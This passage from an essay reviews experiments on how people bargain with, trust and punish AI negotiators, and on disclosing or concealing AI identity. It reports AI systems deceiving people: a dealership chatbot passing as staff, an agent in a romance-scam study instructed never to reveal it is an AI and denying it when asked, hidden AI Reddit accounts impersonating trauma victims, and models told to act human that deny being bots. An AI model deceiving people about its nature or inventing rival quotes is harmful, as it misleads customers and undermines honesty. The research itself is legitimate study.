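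The paper's explanation is that people see AI as driven by reason rather than feeling, and respond by being more calculating themselves. Participants' ratings of the proposer fit this explanation, but participants gave them after deciding, so some may have been justifying their choice. The paper acknowledges that people might also accept more from an AI because they see it as a weaker moral agent or do not expect it to follow fairness norms.

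Other studies have found no difference. Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues, in *Ultimatum Bargaining*, report that people generally did not distinguish between human and algorithmic opponents. *In bot we trust?* (2023) cites a simplified ultimatum game in which people retaliated about equally against robots and humans. In the study by Fu and colleagues, participants accepted 86.0 per cent of unfair opening offers from the AI and 85.3 per cent of those from people.

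A few results go the other way. Fu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Borthakur and others in which people refused disadvantageous offers from an AI more often than comparable offers from a human. They were less likely to refuse an AI's offer when it favored them.

Differences in design, such as how unfair the offers were, could explain much of this conflict. An offer of 10 per cent from a person is insulting and provokes a good deal of anger, so the same offer from a machine could provoke much less. The AI in Fu and colleagues' experiment nearly always offered 40 points out of 100, which most people accept from anyone. That experiment also had only 26 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a true difference of ten percentage points.

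In the three-stage game, a responder who refused an offer could make a counteroffer, which a single ultimatum game doesn't allow. So a refusal could be a bargaining move as well as a punishment.

It also matters whether the game is repeated, because people can use refusals to teach the other player what to offer. *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* cites a multi-round experiment in which participants tried to train an AI to make fair offers. Someone with that aim might refuse more offers from an AI than from a person without being angrier at it. This could explain the result from Borthakur and others if their game was repeated, but Fu and colleagues describe that game as repeated in one passage and one-shot in another.

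Experience can also change reactions within a single experiment. In the last five of Fu and colleagues' ten rounds, participants became significantly less likely to accept unfair offers from humans than from the AI, consistent with the older studies. The researchers suggest that participants gradually came to see humans' low offers as intentional but continued to excuse the AI's.

Finally, people's reactions depend on who receives the machine's earnings. When the AI's earnings could go to another participant, acceptance of its unfair offers rose from 86.0 to 97.6 per cent. Refusing then meant taking money from a person who had not made the offer. Most commercial AI negotiators also earn money for someone, but a customer may feel less reluctant to hurt a large retailer than a fellow student.

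None of this shows what happens when an unfair offer comes with a lie. In the 2000 experiment by Boles and others, responders refused most of the next offers from exposed liars. Repeating that experiment with an AI proposer would show whether people are as willing to lose money to punish a machine's lie as they are to punish a person's.

### When a robot cheats to win

Whether people see intention in a machine's behavior may depend on what it does. Short, Hart and colleagues (2010), in *No Fair!! An Interaction with a Cheating Robot*, had people play rock-paper-scissors against a humanoid robot. With some participants, the robot sometimes claimed to have won rounds it had lost. With others, it changed its hand gesture after seeing theirs. People engaged with the robot more socially, and attributed more of a mind to it, when it cheated than when it played fairly. However, they tended to describe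 the false claims as a malfunction and the changed gestures as cheating.

The extra movement might have made the robot seem more alive. Litoiu, Ullman and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Evidence that Robots Trigger a Cheating Detector in Humans*, with 83 participants. Their robot always changed its gesture, sometimes to win and sometimes to lose or draw. People were far more likely to protest when it cheated to win, and they rated it as less fair and honest. They were reacting to the robot gaining at their expense rather than to the movement itself. Neither experiment included a human cheater, so we can't tell from them whether people would have reacted more strongly to a person.

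These results suggest that people could stop being tolerant of a machine once it seems to be trying to beat them. An AI negotiator that invents a rival quote only says something false, like the robot that announced the wrong winner, so a customer might blame a software error. But the invented quote also helps the agent get a better price, which makes it similar to the changed gesture.

A customer could tell a careless agent from a dishonest one by checking whom the agent's errors benefit. If an honest agent's mistakes are equally likely to help either side, the chance that five mistakes all favour the seller is 1 in 32. Such a run would be good evidence of bias if the customer had counted every error. But people are more likely to notice mistakes that cost them money, so a careless but honest agent could easily seem dishonest.

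## How do people bargain once they are told the other side is an AI?

People bargain differently when they know the other side is a machine, even before it has done anything wrong. Telling them before they start, known as identity disclosure, is the obvious remedy for the deception Giacomelli met in Toronto, where a chatbot passed as a member of staff. Disclosure also sets how much people trust the AI at the start, before any deception is discovered. The main experiments on disclosure involve no lies about prices or rival bids, so they are evidence about this initial trust, not about how people react to a lie.

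In an early test, *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with either a person or a bot. They told about half the truth about their partner and the rest the opposite, to separate the effect of how a partner plays from the effect of what people believe it to be.

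The bot ran a learning algorithm that rewarded cooperation, tolerated occasional lapses and punished prolonged defection. Participants cooperated 46 per cent of the time with bots and 41 per cent with people, mainly because cooperation declined over the rounds between people but stayed steady with the bot. But participants who thought their partner was a bot cooperated about ten percentage points less, whether or not they were right. A bot that passed as human therefore got more cooperation than a real person did, but disclosing that it was a bot removed the whole advantage.

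Neither fifty rounds of experience nor advice removed the penalty. Before the game, the researchers told 190 people that the data favoured treating the bot like a human, but the message did not change how they played.

The bot's learning may have helped the penalty persist. The bot updated its estimate of the payoff it would get from its partner, and the lower the estimate, the less it tried to establish mutual cooperation. People defected more against bots that disclosed their identity, which lowered those bots' estimates. Some of the gap in later rounds could therefore be people reacting to a bot that had become less cooperative.

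### Playing against ChatGPT

Later experiments replaced the game-playing bot with a language model that acted for a person, and used games besides the prisoner's dilemma. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), 2,905 people played five games in which an early version of ChatGPT could decide for the other player, who still received the money. In the disclosed conditions, participants made one choice in case the other player decided and another in case ChatGPT did. In the undisclosed condition, they made a single choice without knowing which they faced.

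In the stag hunt, each player earns 8 points if both cooperate and 4 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player earns 1 and the other earns 5. In the coordination game, each player picks one of five planets, and both earn more if they pick the same one.

| Decision | Person on the other side | ChatGPT on the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the other player (trust game) | 74% | 62% |
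| Returned to a player who had trusted them, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperated in the stag hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Picked the most popular planet | 69% | 60% |
| Offered in the ultimatum game, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |
| Lowest offer they would accept, out of 10 | 4.12 | 4.17 |

All seven differences are statistically significant, although the last is tiny. The design may have exaggerated them, because asking people for two answers side by side encourages them to give different ones. The penalty was not significantly smaller among people who had used ChatGPT before, or when the other player could personalise ChatGPT by answering seven questions about their own character, such as whether they preferred fairness or efficiency.

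Surprisingly, the penalty vanished when delegation was secret. Dvorak and colleagues combined the decisions into an index of how much they contributed to the players' payoffs. The index was 0.71 when the other player had kept the decision and 0.63 when they had openly handed it to ChatGPT. Players secretly delegated 41 per cent of their decisions, so the index would have been about 0.68 if people had averaged the two reactions in that proportion. It was 0.71, so people behaved as if they were dealing with a person even though they expected others to delegate.

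Lower trust in ChatGPT was warranted in the trust game, where it often kept the money, but not in the stag hunt, where it always cooperated. Everyone who defected against it in the stag hunt got 5 points when they could have had 8. Participants had no way to learn this, because they played each game once in each role and never saw the results in between.

### Three players and one pot

In a two-player negotiation, people can penalize a machine only by offering it a worse deal or refusing to deal, but with a third player they can also make a deal that leaves the machine out. Godazgar and colleagues put 2,234 people in the United States into groups of three, which divided 12 points in each of ten rounds. Any two players could settle the split by staying on it for ten seconds, and all three could also agree. Each point was worth 25.5 pence at the start of a round and fell steadily to zero over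 two minutes.

Every player was a person, but the screen labelled each opponent as human or AI. Because the labels were random and players did not see their own, a label could affect a player's earnings only through how others responded to it. Afterwards, about 9 per cent of participants said they had doubted that the AI players were real, which may have made the effect slightly smaller.

In groups with both labels, players earned an average of 87.9 pence a round if they appeared as human and 72.5 pence if they appeared as AI, which is the 18 per cent gap mentioned earlier. Those with the AI label took part in the final agreement in 83.5 per cent of rounds, against 88.2 per cent for the others. When they did take part, they got 87.3 pence instead of 99.6. The gap can be split by changing one of these factors at a time and holding the other at its average:

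exclusion: (0.882 − 0.835) × (99.6 + 87.3) / 2 ≈ 4.4 pence

worse terms: (99.6 − 87.3) × (0.882 + 0.835) / 2 ≈ 10.6 pence

Worse terms account for 71 per cent of the gap and exclusion for 29 per cent. Godazgar and colleagues point out that a safeguard checking only who got into agreements would miss most of the disadvantage. Even when all three players agreed to the split, the disadvantage was about 11.7 pence a round.

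Opening offers suggest where the money went. The table shows the average first proposal of players who appeared as human, and the last column shows what remains of the 12 points.

| Opponents | Offered to each human | Offered to each AI | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two humans | 3.02 | – | 5.96 |
| One human, one AI | 3.33 | 2.39 | 6.28 |
| Two AIs | – | 2.50 | 7.00 |

Proposers offered a single AI opponent 0.63 points less than a human opponent received in an all-human group. About half of the difference went to the other human and half to the proposer, so people were apparently both favouring the human opponent and helping themselves. These comparisons are between different groups, but the offers made by players who appeared as AI followed the same pattern.

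The AI label changed how players split the money more than it reduced the total. Players in all-AI groups earned 76.8 pence a round, slightly less than the 80.5 pence in all-human groups. Being the only AI or the only human in a group was worse, with an earnings gap of 22.3 pence when a lone AI faced two humans and 11.7 pence when a lone human faced two AIs.

The gap showed little sign of changing over the ten rounds. The best estimate is that it shrank by 0.4 pence a round, which could be chance, but the margin of error is wide enough to allow a total fall of about 11 pence, or most of the gap. The supposed AI players were also really people, so participants could not have discovered that machines were fairer or more reliable than humans.

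Some groups read that the AI players were independent agents, and others that people might have delegated their decisions to them. The penalty was 16.0 pence with the first description and 14.8 pence with the second. Godazgar and colleagues had predicted a clearly smaller penalty for delegates, but did not find one. Their test for whether the two penalties were effectively equal narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051), and the data are compatible with the delegate description halving the penalty or increasing it by about 40 per cent.

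### When a person gets the machine's money

The bargaining experiment by Fu and colleagues seems to contradict this, since people were more willing to accept the AI's unfair offers when another participant might receive its earnings. If people are kinder to an AI when a human benefits, those who have an AI bargain for them should not suffer the full penalty.

The contradiction mostly disappears once offers and responses are considered separately. The human beneficiary changed how people responded to the AI's offers, but it did not make their own offers more generous. Their opening offers averaged 41.7 points out of 100 to a person, 38.2 to an AI and 38.3 to an AI whose earnings might go to someone else. They proposed an even split 27 times out of 130 to people, but only 9 and 11 times to the two kinds of AI. The two experiments agree on offers, the measure they share. In the three-player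 game run by Dvorak and colleagues, people also made lower offers to ChatGPT, even though its earnings always went to a participant.

Concern for other people could plausibly explain the difference between offering and responding. Refusing an offer in the two-player game may destroy the beneficiary's money, so this concern favors accepting. Offering an AI less in the three-player game destroys nothing, and half of what the AI loses may go to another person in the game. Concern for people could then favor either a higher or a lower offer, but the person in the game is easier to picture than someone who may have delegated to a machine.

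The instructions also differed. Fu and colleagues told participants that their own pay might depend on what an AI in the same role had earned from another participant, which implied that the points earned by their AI opponent might go to someone else. This may have made it easy to imagine being the beneficiary, since every participant could be one, whereas reading that an opponent "might have delegated" is less vivid.

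The acceptance result also rests on few refusals. People rejected 18 of 129 unfair offers when nobody would receive the AI's earnings and 3 of 126 when somebody might. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for repeated choices by the same person, but its size is uncertain. If the difference is real, a delegate may do better by making the first offer than by waiting for one, because having a human beneficiary seems to help only when the other side is deciding whether to accept an offer.

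### Lying to a machine

People who are less generous to machines might also be less honest with them. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues cite earlier research in which people broke promises to a computer more readily than promises to a person. In *Decoding Negotiation Dynamics*, Jahan and Mell (2025) looked for something similar in a fuller negotiation over items such as antique lamps and cuckoo clocks. The opponent always followed a script, but the researchers told some participants it was a human and others it was an AI.

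The description made no significant difference to whether people lied or how well they did, though people reported feeling less engaged with the AI (2.96 against 3.38). The lack of a significant difference in lying is only weak evidence that people are equally honest with both, because only 82 people passed the checks and about 20 of them lied. If the two groups were about the same size, the experiment had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference in the share who lied only if that difference was close to 30 percentage points or more.

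Participants' willingness to be seen predicted lying better. They could choose whether to let the opponent see their facial expressions through a webcam, although the system never transmitted them. Of those who refused, 39.3 per cent lied, compared with 16.7 per cent of those who agreed. Those who refused also scored higher. Jahan and Mell suggest that being unseen makes lying easier, but people who already planned to lie may have been more likely to refuse.

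Findings from other research on realistic negotiations are mixed. Fu and colleagues describe a study by Erlei and others in which many people preferred to bargain with a human even when it cost them money. In another, by Sondern and others, people imagining a job negotiation expected to trust an AI less, and giving it an avatar didn't help. But Shen and Jin found that shoppers adjusted their counteroffers less when an algorithm named the price, because they thought its offers were more accurate and better informed. That could be a worse problem than distrust if the algorithm is bluffing. Chen and Huang had people play retailers negotiating with language-model suppliers, and the results mostly resembled those between humans.

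### Pessimism, exploitation or weaker fairness

People might treat machines worse because they expect machines to be selfish, are more willing to exploit them, or do not think they owe them fairness. The games can partly separate these motives because players gain from exploiting a cooperative partner in some games but not in others.

In the stag hunt, someone who wanted to profit from a cooperative machine would cooperate with it. If the other player cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 8p + (1 − p) on average and defecting earns 5p + 4(1 − p), so cooperating is better whenever p is above one half. The fall in cooperation from 76 to 70 per cent therefore makes more sense if people doubted that ChatGPT would cooperate. The same is true of the coordination game, where nobody gains from a mismatch. Participants also rated AI as slightly less trustworthy and cooperative than people,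 at 2.08 against 2.25 on a scale from 0 to 4.

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports that people expected AI to be as cooperative as humans, but took advantage of it more and did not feel guilty. The difference was clearest when the machine had already trusted them, so pessimism about whether it would cooperate cannot explain how they treated it. A follow-up, *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025), compares these American results with new ones from Japan.

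In one trust game, the first player could settle for 30 points each or trust the second, who then chose between 70 points each and keeping 100 while the first got nothing. Americans trusted the AI about as often as they trusted a person (78 and 74 per cent). But when Americans played second, 75 per cent rewarded a person's trust and only 34 per cent rewarded the AI's. In Japan, 66 per cent rewarded a person's trust and 56 per cent rewarded the AI's, a difference that could be due to chance. Americans who had exploited the AI rated their guilt at 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6, while Japanese participants who had done so rated theirs at 2.5.

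Willingness to exploit machines is strong in at least one country but does not seem to be universal. The difference between the countries was statistically significant for second players in the trust game, but not in the prisoner's dilemma. The two samples also came from different recruitment platforms at different times.

Second players in the ChatGPT experiment treated the AI much better than the Americans in Karpus and colleagues' study did, returning only 0.2 points less to ChatGPT than to a person. This may be because a participant would receive the money returned to ChatGPT, whereas the description of the AI in Karpus and colleagues' study didn't mention anyone who would receive it. But the ChatGPT experiment also recruited in Britain and let people return any amount, so the beneficiary may not be the reason.

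If people care less about being fair to a machine, that would explain why their opening offers to it are lower, since the machine has not yet taken any risk they could exploit. In a study by Dvorak and colleagues, participants said they cared less about equality when an AI decided for the other person (2.99 against 3.26 out of 4). But they still expected the machine to be fair to them, and the lowest offer they would accept from ChatGPT was no lower than the lowest they would accept from a person.

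Low offers can also be good tactics, and people could make them without caring any less about fairness. In the experiment by Fu and colleagues, the AI accepted 85 per cent of opening offers and human responders 88 per cent, even though the AI was offered less. People who made the first offer ended up with 56.3 points against the AI and 51.4 against a person. More people reported probing for the lowest acceptable offer when they faced the AI than when they faced a person, though this difference was only marginally significant.

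Pessimism and weaker fairness probably both contribute to the penalty. Exploitation adds to it in some countries, perhaps mainly when no person seems to benefit from the machine's earnings. Evidence that an agent is honest and cooperative should reduce pessimism, but it would not reduce exploitation and could increase it, since the Americans who kept all 100 points knew that the AI had just cooperated with them.

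### The price of disclosure

Who loses from disclosure depends on the bargain. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, people who cooperated more also earned more, so both sides stood to lose when the bot revealed itself. In the three-player game, the total hardly changed, and the other players gained most of what the AI lost. Those players have no reason to regret the disclosure, even though a firm might call both results a loss of efficiency.

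Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues ask whether people might accept machines that pass as human for the sake of better cooperation. Asking for permission each time would reveal the machine, so people would have to agree to a policy in advance. The researchers compare the concealment to orchestras holding auditions behind a screen to prevent bias, but acknowledge that hiding a machine is harder to justify.

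The comparison is weak for negotiators because bargainers have good reasons to want to know that they face software, whereas a musician's sex is irrelevant to how well they play. For example, one customer's bad experience is a much better guide to the next conversation if both are with copies of the same model. The extra cooperation would also depend on people falsely believing that they face a human, and some would eventually find out.

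People who knew only that they might be facing ChatGPT treated it like a person, so a shop might avoid worse treatment by truthfully announcing that AI writes some of its messages without saying which. Even where disclosure laws allowed this, it would withhold the fact that customers most want to know. It would also tempt people to delegate more. Participants in the ChatGPT experiment delegated 38 per cent of their decisions when the other side would know and 41 per cent when it would not. The good treatment might not last either, because it was seen in one-off decisions, and people who met AI often enough might stop assuming that they were dealing with a person.

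The penalty for honest disclosure is not fixed, which is reason for hope. Godazgar and colleagues cite studies in which it was smaller or undetectable when the agents behaved fairly, when the group shared cooperative norms, or when nobody could tell who had contributed what. They also cite research in which people's preferences between human and AI partners changed with experience. The penalty persisted over 50 rounds in one experiment and ten in another, but this is less discouraging than it sounds, because neither experiment gave participants a machine that stayed visibly fairer than a human partner. In the first, the bot became less cooperative as people defected against it, and in the second, the "AI" players were people who bargained like everyone else.

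## What changes when people find out only afterwards?

Zack Giacomelli had already booked an appointment to sell his car when he learned by phone that "Quinn" was a chatbot. If he had read this in a notice at the top of the chat, he would have learned only that he was dealing with a machine. Because he found out afterwards, he also learned that the dealership, BMW Toronto, had let him believe he was dealing with a person. If he had then refused to do business there, he might have disliked bargaining with software, resented the concealment, or both. Having a human salesperson take over the conversation would have addressed his dislike of bargaining with software but not his resentment of the concealment.

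The two facts also justify different amounts of distrust. Learning that a firm hid its use of a software negotiator is stronger evidence of dishonesty than learning that the negotiator is software, because firms that mislead customers about one thing may mislead them about others. Suppose dishonest firms fail to disclose their chatbots 60 per cent of the time, and honest firms fail to do so 20 per cent of the time, mostly through carelessness. Discovering an undisclosed chatbot should then divide the odds that the firm is honest by three, which lowers trust from 0.8 to 0.57. If these hypothetical rates are roughly right, hiding a chatbot justifies a smaller loss of trust than inventing a rival quote.

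Late discovery also forces people to reconsider what they were told. If the hidden agent promised delivery by Friday and the goods came on Friday, the kept promise still counts in its favour. But if it said "I bought the same model for my daughter", the customer has lost a reason for buying.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

An experiment could vary whether the partner is a person or an AI, whether participants know this from the start or learn it after a first deal, and whether the partner tells the truth about something that matters, such as a rival bid. This makes eight groups. In the two groups that learn only afterwards that their partner is a person, the researchers would first have labelled the partner as an AI, so these participants would also discover a concealment, but not one that hid an AI. People bargain differently when they think they face a person, so partners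 would follow a script in the first deal to keep the groups' experiences similar up to the discovery. Each participant would then bargain for money with the same partner again.

The table shows what share of people trust the partner in the second deal, for each of the four groups with honest partners. The results are invented.

| Partner | Known from the start | Learned after the first deal |
|---|---|---|
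| Person | 70% | 60% |
| AI | 62% | 45% |

In this example, trust is 25 percentage points lower for the hidden AI than for the partner participants knew was a person. Of these, 8 points come from the partner being a machine, 10 from concealment of any kind, and 7 from people minding concealment more when the partner is a machine. An experiment that compared only the two AI groups would find a 17-point effect of late discovery, but it could not show whether people react this way to machines in particular.

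Comparing the four groups with dishonest partners would show whether concealment makes a lie about price more damaging. Concealment might add to the damage if people see a pattern of dishonesty, or it might add little because the lie has already destroyed most of their trust.

Such an experiment would need about 770 people to detect a 10-point effect of concealment, and about 3,100 to detect a 10-point difference between the effects of concealment for humans and for machines. None of the studies below used this design, and none had people bargain again with the same party after learning what it was.

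### Telling customers later

*Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) reports the best-known field experiment on the timing of disclosure, though it is now old. The experiment randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to receive a sales call from either a human worker or a voice chatbot. The company disclosed that the caller was a chatbot at the start, after the conversation, after the purchase or never, according to *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (2019), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS.

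Undisclosed chatbots sold as much as proficient workers and about four times as much as inexperienced ones. Disclosure at the start of the call cut purchases by almost 80 per cent, to roughly the level of inexperienced workers. Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt, ended the call sooner and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it gave the same pitch.

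Sales fell less when the disclosure came later. We would expect this if the label mainly stops people from listening, since customers who learn the truth after the conversation have already heard the offer. But the experiment measured sales, and a disclosure made after a purchase cannot prevent that purchase. Customers who felt tricked could have cancelled, complained or hung up on the company's next call, so the result does not show that late disclosure is good for trust, or even for business in the long run.

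The company also volunteered the information. People who hear it from the company may think better of the company than people who work it out alone or read about it in a newspaper, so a planned late disclosure probably damages trust less than other kinds of late discovery.

The 80 per cent figure does not hold in every setting. Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) ran a field experiment with 11,000 truck drivers on YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that matches drivers with loads. When the platform's voice chatbot disclosed that it was a chatbot, response rates fell by only about 11 per cent. Adding interjections and filler words to make it sound more human raised drivers' responses and their intention to accept orders. A driver looking for work has more reason to stay on the line than a customer who did not ask for a sales call, and answering a call is a smaller commitment than buying a financial product.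 Familiarity with AI may matter too. Luo and colleagues found a smaller penalty among customers who had experience of AI, though the ChatGPT experiment described earlier found no significant difference of this kind.

The closest comparison between knowing from the start that AI was involved and finding out afterwards comes from research on public health messages. In an experiment with 1,500 people, Long, Oyewole and colleagues told some participants at the outset that AI had generated a message and told others afterwards. Those who knew from the start found the message less credible and retained 17 per cent less of the information, but the institution behind it kept its credibility. Those told afterwards considered the source much less trustworthy and less transparent.

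Readers who learned about the AI early judged the health message more harshly, while those who learned afterwards judged the sender more harshly. If bargaining works the same way, a customer who knows about the AI from the start will doubt its offer, while one who finds out later will doubt the firm. A firm that looked only at the first sale would notice if disclosure lost it business, but would miss the later loss of trust from concealment. Discovery could do more damage in a negotiation, though, because a customer may have made concessions because of a false belief, which readers of a health message have not.

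### A week with a hidden AI

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, studied scams in which criminals befriend people online for weeks before persuading them to put money into fake investments. To test whether an AI could do the befriending, they had 22 people chat on WhatsApp with two partners for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. The participants believed both partners were human, but one was an agent built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It had an invented life story, made small typing errors, delayed its replies and was instructed never to reveal that it was an AI.

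Participants trusted the agent more than the human, with a significant difference in the overall trust score (p = 0.007) that was clearest for emotional trust. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. Ten people (about 46 per cent) installed the agent's app and four (18 per cent) installed the human's. The comparison was not entirely even, because the human partners were university staff with six hours of training, while the agent was always attentive. Participants sent the agent 70 to 80 per cent of their messages. The two partners also recommended different apps.

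The researchers collected all the trust ratings before they revealed the truth. Afterwards they asked participants whether they were surprised, whether knowing would have changed their responses and what they had liked about the agent, but they did not repeat the trust questions. Repeating them would have taken a few minutes and directly measured how far trust falls when people find out afterwards. Even 22 people would have been enough to detect a large drop.

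One participant briefly suspected the truth and asked the partner whether he was using AI to answer. The agent said it was typing between work projects, and the participant believed it. After the reveal, the participant wrote, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." That sounds more like sadness at losing a friend than anger at being cheated, but it is one remark, from someone who had lost no money and who learned the truth from researchers whose study an ethics board had approved.

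Once they knew that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants picked the right one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this mainly to hindsight bias, the tendency to see earlier events as obvious signs once the outcome is known. A simpler possibility is that people noticed the signs all along and weighed them sensibly both times. Suppose a participant starts with a 2 per cent suspicion that any given partner is a machine, and the agent's messages are 20 times more likely to come from a machine than from a person. The suspicion should rise to only 29 per cent, so it is still reasonable to believe that the partner is human. But if the participant then learns that exactly one of two partners is a machine, and the other partner's messages are equally likely to come from a machine or a person, the probability that the suspected partner is the machine rises to 95 per cent.

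A customer who thinks "I should have known" may decide to trust their own judgement next time, even though the signs were too weak to act on until someone told them the missing fact.

### The hidden accounts on Reddit

On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and ask others to argue against it. In April 2025, its moderators told the whole community that researchers from the University of Zurich had spent months posting AI-generated comments there from accounts that seemed to belong to people. According to the announcement, preserved in the AI Incident Database's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025), the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The researchers had also used a language model to infer users' age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting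 history, to tailor the comments to them.

Reddit had already removed some of the accounts, but the moderators learned about the experiment only when the researchers wrote to them in March. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's ban on undisclosed AI, but said the subject was important enough to justify it. The moderators filed an ethics complaint and asked the university to apologise publicly, conduct an internal review and try to prevent publication. They waited for its reply before telling users, then listed 13 accounts and locked the comments but left them up so that people could see what they had been reading.

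The university's ethics commission replied that it had warned the lead researcher and would review such studies more strictly, but it considered the risks minimal and the findings too important to suppress. After the announcement, however, the university told reporters that the researchers would not publish the results, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reported that, according to the university, they had decided this "of their own accord". Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and the company improved its tools for detecting similar accounts.

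Users left about 1,500 comments on the announcement, some of them about trust, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Sara Gilbert, research director at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people would still trust that they were not talking to bots, and whether the forum could do its job if they didn't. A Retraction Watch reader commented that this trust had been misplaced to begin with. Another replied that if AI became common in such debates, they would stop letting anything they read there change their mind.

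The first reader has a point, since trust that depends on not knowing about the bots is not calibrated. But a few dozen bot accounts on a busy forum are weak evidence that any particular commenter is a bot. They are much better evidence that people cannot recognize bots by reading their comments, which could reasonably make users more careful with every personal story on the forum.

The outcry is a poor measure of how people react to a hidden AI, because users had several other reasons to be angry. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of the released comments, lists the lack of consent, the broken rule, the impersonation of trauma victims and the unauthorised personalisation. Human researchers who invented a rape for an experiment would also have caused an outcry. People who comment on an announcement are also not a random sample of those who read it.

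The forum's records could provide better evidence. Users award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. If the discovery made people less willing to be persuaded, they should have awarded fewer deltas per post in the following months, compared with earlier trends or with similar forums. However, this would measure distrust of other commenters. Nobody could measure renewed trust in the hidden accounts, because Reddit suspended them.

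### People taken for bots

Once people know that machines sometimes pass as human, they can also mistake humans for machines. *RealityTest* (2026), a study of how people ask whether they are talking to an AI, includes an online thread titled "Call center workers are tired of being mistaken for AI".

The best figures on how often people suspect a human of being an AI come from a crisis helpline in India where trained people answer every chat. Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026), in *Are you an AI?*, used a language model to search 75,777 WhatsApp conversations for signs that a client suspected this of the counsellor. The share of conversations with such signs rose from 0.8 per cent in June 2024 to 2.6 per cent in March 2025. Clients often became suspicious when the counsellor did not answer a question directly or when replies seemed repetitive or impersonal. Most of these suspicions were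 probably wrong, although some clients may have been reacting to the automated messages that open many of the chats, and a counsellor may occasionally have used AI in secret.

Human negotiators also avoid questions about their lowest price, repeat their position and take time to reply, so these ordinary bargaining tactics could make an honest person look like a machine.

When a counsellor reassured a client who suspected they were talking to a bot, 55 per cent of clients became less suspicious and another 28 per cent moved on. When the counsellor steered back to the client's problem instead, 52 per cent kept pressing, ended the conversation or became frustrated. Counsellors chose how to respond, so some of the difference may come from the clients rather than the responses. Still, ignoring the question seems to be a poor strategy for a person mistaken for a bot.

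People mistaken for AI can earn less in bargaining, as did those whom the screen labelled as AI in the three-player game. They were also less attractive partners to players labelled as human. Godazgar and colleagues report that when a player labelled as human faced one opponent with each label, 63 per cent of their two-player deals were with the one labelled as human. Players could not see their own label, so they could not correct it. A human negotiator whose customer silently suspects a bot is in the same position, and may think the customer's offers are low because the customer bargains hard.

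People who knew only that they might be facing ChatGPT treated it like a person, so a vague suspicion may do less harm than a label. But they had not just been deceived. Someone who has recently discovered a hidden chatbot might respond to the same doubt by treating the other party like a machine, though no study here tested this.

*When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (2026) examined the records of Botometer, a public service that estimates how likely a Twitter account is to be automated. People mostly checked ordinary, established accounts that posted about politics in English, rather than new ones, so suspicion does not seem to fall mainly on the accounts most likely to be bots. The checked accounts were more likely than comparable ones to become inactive later. Some may have been bots that the platform removed, while others may have belonged to people who stopped using them,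 so this difference does not show how often the suspicions were right.

An honest person can say that they are human, but this is useful evidence only if machines don't say it too. Gressel and colleagues told three leading models of the time to act human, then asked each model five plain questions, such as "Are you a bot?", 20 times each. None of the answers disclosed that the model was an AI. If hidden machines always deny being machines, a customer who thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of facing one should still think so after hearing a denial. If 80 per cent of them admitted it when asked, a denial would reduce the chance to about 5 per cent. Human negotiators therefore have their own reason to want machines to answer truthfully.

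## Which apologies, explanations or amends restore trust in a machine?

When a customer discovers that a company's chatbot denied being a machine or invented a rival quote, the company or the chatbot can apologise, deny the accusation, explain what happened, promise to do better or pay the customer back. Researchers have tested most of these responses with robots and chatbots, but nearly always after a mistake rather than a lie. Research on people suggests that mistakes and lies call for different responses.

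### Why a denial can beat an apology

In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) asked 200 students to imagine hiring a tax accountant. The students watched a recorded interview in which the recruiter mentioned hearing that the applicant had understated a client's capital gains on a tax return. Depending on the recording, the alleged reason was either that she did not know the tax code well enough or that she had done it on purpose. She then either admitted it, apologised and said it would not happen again, or denied it and blamed office politics.

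The apology generally worked better than the denial when the accusation was about competence, and worse when it was about honesty. Matching the response to the accusation affected opinions of the applicant much more than decisions about her. It explained about 19 per cent of the variation in ratings of her integrity, but only 4 per cent in willingness to hire her and 2 per cent in the responsibilities students would give her. It had no significant effect on a general measure of students' willingness to take risks with her. Fuoli et al., in *Denial outperforms apology*, report that later experiments also favoured denial when someone was accused of deliberately abusing trust for personal gain.

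Kim and colleagues explain the result by how people judge character. A skilled accountant can have a bad day, so one error is weak evidence of incompetence. But people assume that an honest accountant would never falsify a tax return, so a single case is strong evidence of dishonesty. An apology both admits fault and signals regret. After a mistake, the admission does little harm and the regret helps. After a lie, the admission convinces people that the person is dishonest, and later good behaviour does little to change their minds, because dishonest people also behave well when it suits them.

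The earlier example of the wholesaler shows how much an admission can lower trust. Suppose the wholesaler starts with trust of 0.8, hears a rumour that the agent invented a quote, and thinks there is an even chance that it is true. Trust should then be about 0.60, midway between 0.33 if the quote was false and 0.86 if it was real. A confession lowers trust to 0.33, whereas a denial leaves it at 0.60 if the wholesaler thinks any agent would deny the rumour, true or not.

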